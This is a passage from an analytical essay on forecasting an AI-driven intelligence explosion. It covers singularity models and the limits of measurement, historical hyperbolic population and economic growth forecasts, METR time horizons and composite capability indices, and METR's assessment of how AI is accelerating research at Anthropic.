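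In this model, the uncertainty about the date of the singularity shrinks as the date approaches, but it stays just as large relative to the time left.

After any improvement, the rest of the process is statistically identical to the whole process, except that every arrival rate is multiplied by the same factor. If each improvement is a doubling, the expected time to the singularity is always about 4.2 times the expected wait for the next doubling, and the central 90 per cent range runs from about 2.1 to 7.1 times that wait. This range is 9.7 to 31.9 months when the expected wait is 4.5 months, and 2.1 to 7.1 months when it is one month. The range gets shorter in months, but its upper end remains about 3.3 times its lower end.

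This makes preparation harder. Suppose a government needs twelve months to put a response in place and wants a 95 per cent chance of finishing before the singularity. It has to start while the expected doubling time is still at least 5.6 months. The example begins with a doubling time of 4.5 months, so the government would already be too late.

These ranges assume that the observer knows all the parameters. Uncertainty about the parameters is a separate and possibly larger problem, though more data can reduce it. Li and colleagues took a published estimate that put r between 0.73 and 2.09 with 90 per cent probability, and calculated the waiting time in the smooth version of the model, which has no random arrivals. Among the cases with r above 1, the median wait was 17.3 months, but 15 per cent took more than five years and 7 per cent more than ten. The average wait was infinite, even though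 every case ends in a singularity, because values of r barely above 1 lead to extremely long waits.

Li and colleagues also prove that adding any fixed delay to the feedback loop removes the singularity, which agrees with Ord's result about generation times.

### Returns over a finite range

Li and colleagues assume an observer who knows which two equations to compare. Ord concludes, more pessimistically, that if the form of the equation is unknown, measurements of returns over a finite range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion.

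The relevant measure of returns is elasticity, the percentage by which the speed of progress rises when capability rises by 1 per cent. In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, elasticity is p at every level of A, so measuring it at any level is enough to tell whether capability blows up. In the general equation dA/dt = f(A), elasticity can change with A, and Ord's blow-up condition depends on the total time needed for all future gains. AI takes a finite time to cross the range that researchers have measured, so whether capability blows up depends entirely on the range they haven't measured.

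Suppose elasticity is 1.39 until capability has risen a thousandfold, and 1 from then on. Measurements taken during that rise would match the singular example above, but growth would later become exponential. Now suppose instead that elasticity is 0.5 for the first thousandfold gain and 2 afterwards. Early measurements would show slower-than-exponential growth, even though the process ends in a singularity.

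Rising growth rates don't show that growth is hyperbolic either. Ord gives the example of a capability measure, A, that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. This growth is super-exponential, and someone who assumed a power law would conclude that it was hyperbolic. But if the monthly rate keeps rising by 10 percentage points, A grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), where t is in months, and is finite at every date.

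If elasticity stayed at 1.39 for just one more thousandfold gain, society would have a great deal to deal with, whether or not a singularity followed. This makes the result less damaging for short forecasts. But a forecaster still has to assume that the measured elasticity will hold over that gain, and the measurements don't establish that it will.

Even if a forecast uses the right functional form, measurement error can leave the outcome uncertain. Near the threshold, small differences in returns lead to very different outcomes, and Ord notes that measurements of intelligence are rough and noisy. For example, Tadepalli's estimate of efficiency returns is too uncertain to show whether those returns are above or below the threshold.

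### The choice of scale

Whether capability grows linearly, exponentially or faster can depend on which scale researchers choose to measure it. So far, we have assumed that it has a natural scale.

Chess ratings show how the same progress can look linear in one unit and exponential in another. In the underlying statistical model, every player has a strength, and the odds that one player beats another equal the ratio of their strengths. An Elo rating is the logarithm of that strength, scaled so that a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. If a program gains 100 points a year, its rating grows linearly, but its odds against an opponent of fixed strength grow exponentially, by about 78 per cent a year. Ord notes that researchers sometimes contrast chess, where AI has improved roughly linearly, with fields where it improves exponentially, but this contrast may come from the units.

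Taking logarithms can turn super-exponential growth into exponential or linear growth, but it can't remove a singularity. If strength went to infinity at some date, its logarithm would go to infinity at the same date. The same is true of any two measures if neither can grow without limit unless the other does too.

Reliability and mean time between failures, the pair in Ord's earlier example, don't have this relationship. Suppose a system works through a series of one-hour tasks and completes 90 per cent of them, so that it fails once every ten hours on average. If its reliability rises by one percentage point a month, its mean time between failures is 11 hours after one month, 20 hours after five, 100 hours after nine and infinite after ten. This is hyperbolic growth with a singularity at month ten, but the system has only stopped failing at one kind of task. Physicists call something similar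 a coordinate singularity, meaning an infinity that comes from the choice of measurement and disappears under another.

Ord says METR's time horizon is somewhat like a mean time between failures. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in the test, however long the task. It could still lack abilities that the test doesn't cover, such as learning continually from experience, and other systems could be much better at harder problems of the same kind.

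Equal multiples of the time horizon may not be equal steps in ability either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. They estimated how difficult each task was for AI from the systems' successes and failures, then compared that with how long the task takes people. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Nguyen and Fithian see no prior reason why the roughly straight-line relationship found elsewhere in the data should hold for longer tasks.

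Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially. They estimated each system's ability directly, on a logarithmic scale much like Elo. After rescaling, these abilities almost exactly matched the logarithms of METR's time horizons. Exponential growth in hours is therefore nearly linear growth in ability, and neither description is more correct unless there is some further reason to care about hours or about odds of success.

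### What early data can still show

Even so, early data shift probabilities, which is all forecasters need. The size of that shift varies enormously with the question.

An early measurement provides very little evidence about which of the two ceilings is correct. Suppose a forecaster thinks ceilings of 1,000 and 1,000,000 are equally likely, then measures a capability of 32 after five doublings, with a 95 per cent error range of a factor of two either way. The probability of the higher ceiling rises from 50 per cent to 50.1 per cent. A reading of 1,023 after ten doublings, with the same error range, would instead raise it to about 88 per cent.

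Evidence of acceleration arrives sooner. In the example with 10 per cent improvements, an observer who had to decide whether growth was accelerating after 15 improvements, around month seven, would be wrong about 27 per cent of the time by the same approximation. That is much better than guessing but too unreliable for most purposes. In Moss's analysis, the most flexible curve gave no support to time horizons growing slower than exponentially. But when he fitted a curve with a singularity, the data hardly changed his starting assumptions about when the singularity would occur.

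Ord likewise counts an elasticity above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion and an elasticity below 1 as limited evidence against one. He also suggests looking at how elasticity has been changing. An elasticity that has stayed at 1.2 over several doublings is better evidence of continued acceleration than one that has fallen from 1.4 to 1.2 over the last few. He further suggests collecting data on generation time, including how quickly and how far developers can shorten it. Two companies might have identical capability curves, one because each round of research brings larger gains and the other because its rounds are getting shorter. Only the second company's record shows that rounds can shorten, which any singularity requires. Ord thinks governments could require leading companies to report their generation times, especially for initial training and for later training on problems with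 checkable answers.

Data on how fast efficiency is improving would also help. In Tadepalli's simulations, uncertainty about this rate accounted for 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether a software intelligence explosion occurs, more than any other parameter.

All these data concern speed. To estimate a ceiling, Sandberg and colleagues recommend learning as much as possible about the process behind the curve. For example, an epidemic can't infect more people than the population contains, and that limit is known before the first case. They also tested how much knowing the growth rate helps. Using five noisy points from before the inflection of a curve with a ceiling of 1, their average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. Their starting assumptions already centred on the correct ceiling, which made accurate estimates easier.

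## Centuries of population and economic growth

Measurements of AI cover a few decades at most. Estimates of world population and economic output go back thousands of years and seem to show growth speeding up for much of that time. Forecasters therefore use them to study how accelerating trends behave in the long run, and the date predicted by one such forecast has already arrived.

### The 1960 population forecast

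Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, calculated that world population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. Models of animal populations usually assume that crowding slows growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and colleagues thought humans might be an exception because they communicate. A larger population could cooperate better against natural hazards, so its growth rate might rise with its size. Their equation was

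N = 1.79 × 10^11 / τ^0.99

where N is the number of people and τ (tau) is the number of years left before the critical date. They chose the date and the other two constants to fit 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. The curve typically missed these by about 7 per cent. It is a hyperbola, on which population roughly doubles each time the remaining time halves.

They put a margin of 5.5 years on the date. They also claimed that Charlemagne, using the same equation and the evidence available to him, could have predicted it to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. This shows that the earlier estimates gave roughly the same date as the later ones, but nobody made those forecasts at the time.

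The date has now passed, and about 8.3 billion people are alive. The table compares the curve with actual population. Population figures up to 1990 come from Kremer (1993), *Population Growth and Technological Change*, and later ones are rounded United Nations estimates. Each growth rate is the yearly average over the following decade.

| Year | Curve (billions) | Actual (billions) | Growth on the curve | Actual growth |
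|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 3.1% | 1.5% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 8.9% | 1.2% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | | |

The forecast curve stayed within about 12 per cent of actual population for forty years. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, pointed out that in 1994, halfway to the critical date, population was still above the forecast. But the growth rate, which had to keep rising for the forecast to come true, had peaked at 2.1 per cent in 1968 (Roodman, 2020, *Modeling the Human Trajectory*). Anyone who watched only total population would have thought the forecast was on track for nearly thirty years after the growth rate peaked.

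Population growth slowed because birth rates fell. Von Foerster and colleagues expected technology to keep everyone fed, and thought only a deliberate control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", could stop the growth. It would have to reduce the average family to just over two children, which they expected to be extraordinarily difficult. Women had about five children each in the early 1960s and now have a little over two, mostly because richer and better-educated couples wanted smaller families.

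### People and ideas

Kremer, an economist, explained both the long acceleration and its end. His simplest model makes two assumptions. The first is that each person has the same chance of inventing something, so the level of technology, A, improves at a percentage rate proportional to population, p:

(1/A) dA/dt = gp

where g is research productivity per person. The second is that population expands until income per person falls back to subsistence, so better technology leads to more people and not to richer ones. If land accounts for a third of output, population grows three times as fast as technology. More people produce more ideas, which support more people, and the growth rate of population is proportional to its size. That is almost exactly the 1960 hyperbola.

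Kremer's data run from one million BC to 1990 and roughly fit this pattern. In the year 1, the world had about 170 million people, and the population was growing by 0.06 per cent a year. In 1900 it had 1.6 billion, growing by 0.8 per cent. The pattern had long interruptions, including the thirteenth century, the time of the Mongol invasions, when the population did not grow. Kremer also compared societies that had no contact with one another and found that those with larger initial populations had faster technological change.

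In a fuller version of the model, population takes time to respond to better technology, so incomes gradually rise. If people have fewer children once they are rich enough, population growth eventually falls. New ideas then no longer lead to population growth, although a larger population could still come up with more ideas.

The good fit over two millennia was therefore evidence that this feedback had operated for a long time, but it could not show whether the feedback would continue at incomes few people had reached before 1960.

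### World output as a random process

Economic output may be a better guide than population to how much people can innovate. Roodman studied gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BC to 2019. His series starts at $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, or $400 a year for each of 4 million people, and ends at $73.6 trillion.

Roodman added randomness to his model to account for events such as plagues, wars and lucky inventions, hoping this would make an explosion possible but not inevitable. In the model, the growth rate tends to rise as output rises, and random shocks carry forward into later growth. He explained in a later comment that his fitted exponent is about 0.55, so a doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 per cent. He simulated 10,000 histories starting in 10,000 BC, and real history stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles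 of the simulations.

Randomness barely changed the forecast. In the forecast starting from 2019, the median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either side, and the chance that output never becomes infinite is 1 in 10^69. These figures assume that the model has the right form. Roodman doesn't believe output can become infinite, so he treats the result as a puzzle about the model.

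He also tested how well the model would have predicted each observation from earlier data alone. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the forecast from data up to 1700. The next two observations, for 1870 and 1913, were also above the 90th percentile, even though each forecast took earlier growth into account. The model therefore underestimated growth in the industrial era. It overestimated recent decades, and all four observations since 1990 were low in the forecast range. The smooth version of the curve reaches $500 trillion in 2037, which would require growth of about 11 per cent a year from 2019, several times the actual rate.

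Roodman then tried models with several inputs. If output goes toward better technology as well as more workers and machines, growth usually explodes. When he added natural resources that production uses up, output exploded and then collapsed. He concludes that the record suggests the economy is unstable and could move sharply up or down.

### Kurzweil's double exponential

In his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote that the computing speed a dollar could buy had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He interpreted this as double exponential growth, which never becomes infinite, but he still expected the twenty-first century to bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000.

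Three doubling times are little evidence for a trend, and the times haven't clearly kept shrinking. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, reports that the speed of the fastest supercomputers grew 82 per cent a year between 2007 and 2016, doubling about every 14 months. This figure measures speed rather than speed per dollar, so it doesn't directly test whether the doubling times kept shrinking. Kurzweil's larger claim also requires general progress to keep pace with computing, which his figures on computers can't establish.

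### Growth in steps

Growth may instead have sped up in a few large jumps. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, the economist Hanson (1998) divided the past two million years into three eras, each with its own constant growth rate. In his 2000 revision, output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and is approaching a doubling every 6.3 years under industry. His equation lets neighbouring eras overlap. Farming replaced hunting fairly abruptly, but the transition to industry was slow because industry and farming made each other more productive. The model's average error was 1.7 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the best hyperbola he could fit.

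Hanson then used three earlier jumps in the growth rate to estimate the effect of another. To get three, he treated the growth of animal brains, whose maximum size doubled about every 34 million years, as the era before hunting. Each jump made growth about 140 to 250 times faster. Another of that size would make the world economy double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The timing was much less clear. Depending on how he compared the lengths of the eras, the transition was due in 1976, in 1996, or between 2067 and 2120.

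In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), Hanson argued that the most likely cause of another large speedup in economic growth would be machines that could do most mental work as well as people. About two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, so a large improvement in almost anything other than labor would affect too little of the economy.

The forecast of about two weeks depends heavily on the choice of equation. Hanson also fitted a plain sum of four exponentials, with an average error of 1.8 per cent, which gives a next doubling time of between 2.6 weeks and four years. In the 2008 article he started from a current doubling time of 15 years, assumed that growth would become 60 to 250 times faster, and arrived at a doubling time of one week to one month, but dividing 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months.

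The 6.3-year doubling time is itself an extrapolation, because the world economy has never grown that fast. Hanson's equation implies that output should have been doubling about every 12 or 13 years by 2020, but in Roodman's data the latest doubling took 19 years.

Hanson tested his models by using only data up to 1900 to predict twentieth-century growth. The sum of exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold, and it grew 37-fold. The version he preferred predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the midpoint of the industrial transition around 2060 instead of 2020. Its estimate of the new doubling time hardly changed, so Hanson considers the timing less reliable than the growth rates. However, the industrial transition was well under way by 1900, so the test doesn't show that anyone could have predicted industrial growth rates from the farming era, which would be the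 closer parallel to forecasting a new era now.

### How reliable the ancient figures are

These studies share much of their ancient data, so they are not independent. Hanson took most of his output series from DeLong (1998), who took his population figures from Kremer and based his estimates of income per person before 1820 largely on assumptions. For most of the premodern period, Kremer relied on an atlas of population history by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who admitted half-jokingly that they had occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky."

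In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Hanson had only two population estimates for the period before 10,000 BC, and in *Testing My Growth Model* he called the data on foragers and early farmers "pretty poor".

Errors in these figures can reverse the conclusion. In Kremer's table, population grew by about 0.037 per cent a year between 10,000 BC and the year 1, and by about 0.061 per cent a year from then until 1500, which looks like acceleration. But if there were 255 million people in the year 1, 50 per cent more than the table shows, the rates would be 0.042 per cent before that year and 0.034 per cent after it, so growth would have slowed. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who disagrees with much of Garfinkel's argument, accepted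 that the real errors could easily be larger than this.

Garfinkel also fitted a growth equation to the population data up to 1700. He could not rule out exponential growth, which would mean that the growth rate did not rise before the Industrial Revolution. He thinks a single change in the centuries around that revolution explains the evidence at least as well as hyperbolic growth since the start of farming.

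Christiano replied that such comparisons unfairly favor a series of steps. Hanson's model has eight adjustable numbers and the 1960 hyperbola has three, so the steps should fit better even if growth was smooth. He added that growth since 1500, where the data are best, rose over several centuries and fits badly with sudden jumps between constant rates. Garfinkel answered that even the figures for 1500 to 1800 are largely guesses. American crops such as potatoes and maize also reached the rest of the world then, and may have caused a one-off surge in population.

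Roodman's tests suggest that the nineteenth century broke with the earlier pattern, and he accepts that growth may have accelerated in separate episodes. He gives significant weight to the possibility that no more episodes will come. But he notes that accelerating in episodes could still lead to explosive growth. If output doubled every two weeks after the next episode Hanson projects, the one after that could follow within days.

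### Testing for a singularity in recent statistics

Nordhaus searched modern economic statistics, which are far more reliable than older ones, for signs of an approaching singularity. In his model, the outcome depends on how easily information can replace labour, energy and materials. If it can replace them easily, rapid progress in computing spreads to the whole economy. Otherwise, the slowly improving inputs hold growth back. Hanson's *Failed Singularity Model* describes a simulation in which capital becomes 10 per cent more productive every year while labour stays fixed. If capital can replace labour easily enough, economic growth accelerates even though the pace of innovation never changes.

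One of Nordhaus's tests covered 89 categories of American consumer spending since 1929. If consumers substituted readily, they would spend a growing share of their money on the goods whose prices fell fastest, and progress in those goods would count for more and more. The data generally showed the opposite. He also found that productivity growth was slowing. Gulf News' *Robot-driven super productivity still a fantasy* describes two further tests, in which the price of investment goods relative to wages was not falling at an accelerating rate and capital was not rising rapidly relative to output. Four of the six predictions that Hanson lists had the wrong sign. Nordhaus concluded that a singularity is not near, interpreted in a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum as not before 2100.

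These results are good evidence that computers had not caused explosive economic growth by the 2010s. They are much weaker evidence about AI that automates research, because Nordhaus was testing whether information replaces other inputs, which he distinguishes from growth driven by faster invention.

Aggregate statistics might also give very little warning. In Hanson's example of the next jump, the transition becomes noticeable in 2041, when growth is 6 per cent above its previous rate. A year earlier the difference is less than 0.4 per cent, so an economy that had been growing at 3 per cent would be growing at less than 3.012 per cent. Within six years of 2041, the economy would grow by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

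Nordhaus's most useful finding for AI forecasts may be that American productivity growth did not accelerate between 1940 and 2014, even though the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53 per cent a year. Very fast progress in one technology can continue for decades without speeding up overall economic growth.

### From past growth to AI

Although the data are poor, the long record shows that growth of 2 or 3 per cent a year is not a law. World output would rise from Roodman's figure for 10,000 BC to his figure for 2019 in about 360 years at 3 per cent, or about 540 years at 2 per cent. A tenfold error in the ancient figure would change these times by little more than a century, so growth must have been far slower for nearly all of the 12,000 years between the two dates.

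Christiano's answer to whether growth will accelerate again is "maybe, maybe not". He considers this a large change from the common assumption that the future will resemble the recent past. In *Historical economic growth trends*, the research group AI Impacts also finds it unclear whether forecasters should rely on the long acceleration or the recent slowdown.

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, notes that world output accelerated over the past 10,000 years, but output per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for the past 150. He argues that growth theory can explain both facts once it includes the fall in birth rates. For most of history, higher output supported more people, who produced more ideas, which raised output further. AI that outperformed human experts across nearly all cognitive work could restore that feedback, because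 companies could spend the extra output on more computers to run it, and the supply of computers doesn't depend on how many children people want.

The historical record makes another large acceleration plausible, but the size of that acceleration is very uncertain. Only two earlier transitions changed the growth rate of a human economy. They had different causes, and neither involved a workforce that people could copy. The record also doesn't establish an upper limit on growth, since population growth fell below its hyperbolic trend without reaching any physical limit. And because the record measures effects on the economy, it can't show how capable AI would become. A forecaster can reasonably use it to give some probability to growth many times faster than today's, but not to choose between a doubling time of two weeks and one of four years.

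The 1960 forecast also suggests which data to collect, because the change appeared in birth rates decades before it appeared in total population. For AI, the closest equivalent to birth rates is the elasticity that Ord suggests tracking, since capabilities could also stay on trend for some time after elasticity began to fall.

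## Measurements of current AI progress

Several measures suggest that AI progress has already sped up at least once. The best known is METR's time horizon. METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic provides the most detailed evidence about a single company.

### How METR builds time horizons

To measure a time horizon, METR first estimates how long its tasks take people. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check whether an attempt succeeded. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt the tasks, and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. An AI agent attempts every task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to these results, which estimates the agent's chance of success at each task length. The 50 per cent time horizon is the length at which that chance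 is one half.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on tasks they complete. An agent with that horizon succeeds at about half of two-hour tasks on average, but its chances vary from task to task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, and someone who already knew the code might finish much sooner.

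METR first estimated in March 2025 that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and found faster recent growth.

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

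The doubling time of AI models' time horizons since 2023 is a little over four months on METR's new tasks. Growth has been faster among newer models on both the old and new tasks, but changing the tasks changed the estimates for the same models. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

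Errors in the human completion times affect the estimated growth rate less than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) tried several ways of handling these errors, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent. Accounting for people's failed attempts, however, raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. An error that multiplies every task's length by the same factor shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope, but the slope would change if that factor grew with task length. This could happen, for example, if stronger professionals had attempted the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

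### Tasks beyond the limit

METR's method requires tasks that the best agents fail. If an agent succeeds at most of the longest tasks, its time horizon is longer than those tasks, and the fitted estimate depends on a handful of failures. The 2026 set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had timed people on five of these and relied on estimates for the other 26.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, that interval covers more than a year of progress. METR issued its warning about horizons above 16 hours in May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

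Longer tasks would raise the limit, but one attempt at a 200-hour task takes a person five working weeks, and METR needs several successful attempts to get a good average. Each task also has to be a single piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could divide them up.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and warned in the title that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they added open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at judgement than at coding.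 When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

One likely reason is that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works best when a computer can check success quickly. The original time horizons therefore measured the kind of work where AI was improving most easily.

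### Composite indices

Another way to extend the range of measurement is to combine many tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, places models and benchmarks on one scale. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty, D:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The number a determines how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. Different models are tested on different benchmarks, but with enough overlap to link old models and easy benchmarks with new models and hard ones. The index does not require data on how long tasks take humans.

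It still needs tests that the best models have not mastered. Suppose a is 0.1. A model 10 points above a benchmark's difficulty scores 73 per cent, one 30 points above scores 95 per cent and one 40 points above scores 98 per cent. Going from 30 to 40 points above raises the score by only 3 percentage points, a difference that a few faulty questions could hide.

The post *METR Time Horizons*, written after METR's January update, compares METR's time horizons with the Epoch index. Progress on the Epoch index became roughly twice as fast in early 2024, around when growth in time horizons also sped up. This makes it less likely that METR's choice of tasks produced the whole speedup, although both measures rely heavily on work with checkable answers.

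The post attributes the change mainly to reinforcement learning. Companies had been using little computing power for it, so they could increase that amount very quickly for a while. Once it took up a large share of their total computing power, it could grow only as fast as the total. The post therefore predicted that progress would slow again in 2026 or 2027. Even a temporary speed-up can permanently raise capability, however. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months would leave time horizons about ten times longer than two years of doubling every seven months.

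### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the predicted slowdown had not reached Anthropic by that month. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company for eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the assessment, says METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free.

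METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It said a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising. The main calculation uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. The table's last column shows how many months of progress at the earlier pace would fit into one year.

| Estimate | Pace relative to earlier period | Months of earlier progress in a year |
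|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 | 23 |
| 95 per cent interval | 1.5 to 2.8 | 18 to 34 |
| Range under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 | 13 to 35 |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 | 17 |

METR gives two possible reasons why the estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would make the comparison misleading.

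METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 per cent. If so, AI's contribution by itself would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to it in late 2025. AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life".

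Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. Partway through, it also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies if it criticised redactions, and disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic.

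In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks METR is implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. He may be right, but METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. The redactions are a reason to give METR's overall judgement some weight beyond the published numbers, but the full data might not settle the matter.

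The published numbers also fit other patterns of growth. dprkay (2026) replotted METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and suggested that a substantial jump came with Mythos, a class of Anthropic models larger than its Opus class. A jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fits the data well. If so, Anthropic has accelerated, but part of the past year's gain came from a single increase in model size.

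Mowshowitz accepts that a jump without lasting acceleration could explain the data from released models alone. He argues that the unreleased models rule this out, and dprkay agrees. However, two of the unreleased models share dates with released ones and may be different versions of them, so the graph may contain fewer independent measurements than points.

### What companies report about themselves

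In a public document in August, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling of the pace of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the document gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

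A doubling in the rate of progress matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic meets it when capabilities improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. She thinks Anthropic has crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agrees that catastrophic risks from them were low. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

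Measures of how much work AI does have risen much faster than the pace of progress. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the share of research and development work AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic also reported that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It said this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

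Staff's own estimates are even less reliable. In a trial METR ran in 2025, developers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they could use AI, but believed that AI had made them faster. AI has improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current tools, but the trial is still a good reason to distrust people's impressions of their own productivity. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) also concluded that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and how Anthropic framed the questions.

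OpenAI's indicators likewise show very wide use of AI but clear gaps in its abilities. Chan and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that practically all its teams use AI assistance, and that agents that run code help train, evaluate and secure future models. They also report that GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

Google describes equally wide use of AI in a statement that Chan and colleagues also quote. The company says it uses AI in nearly all its coding, technical design and development of research ideas, though the amount varies by task. Wide use alone does not show how much AI speeds up the improvement of a company's models.

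### Computing power for experiments

AI companies use computing power both to train their final models and to run experiments that show how to train them. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that METR ruled out only training compute as a cause of the acceleration. Anthropic may also have given its researchers far more computing power for experiments.

Tadepalli uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast if computing power for experiments were twice its trend level and everything else were unchanged. Tadepalli expects that this computing power did grow faster than its trend, because a sensible company gives researchers more experiments to run when AI makes them more effective. He concludes that the extra experiments were probably about as important as the direct help from AI.

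With experiments contributing a factor of 1.24, this explanation accounts for about a third of a 1.9-fold acceleration, measured in logarithms because the factors multiply. Other causes would still have to make progress about 1.5 times as fast. To account for half of the acceleration, experiments would need to contribute a factor of about 1.38. That would take about 2.8 times the trend level of computing power, if the model's relationship held at larger multiples.

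Tadepalli also doubts that AI has helped researchers as much as they say. In informal polls at Anthropic, reported speed-ups reached 12 times in October. He had earlier used a figure of 7 times, which in Greenblatt's model makes overall progress about 1.6 times as fast. But if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98 per cent of its researchers to losing its best AI models. This calculation assumes that the value of a researcher rises with the square of their speed, so one who is seven times as fast is worth 49 working at normal speed.

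OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team's headcount or computing power they would give up to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. The median answer was 40 per cent of headcount or 30 per cent of computing power. By the same calculation, these answers imply that each researcher is only about 1.3 times as fast and overall progress is about 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

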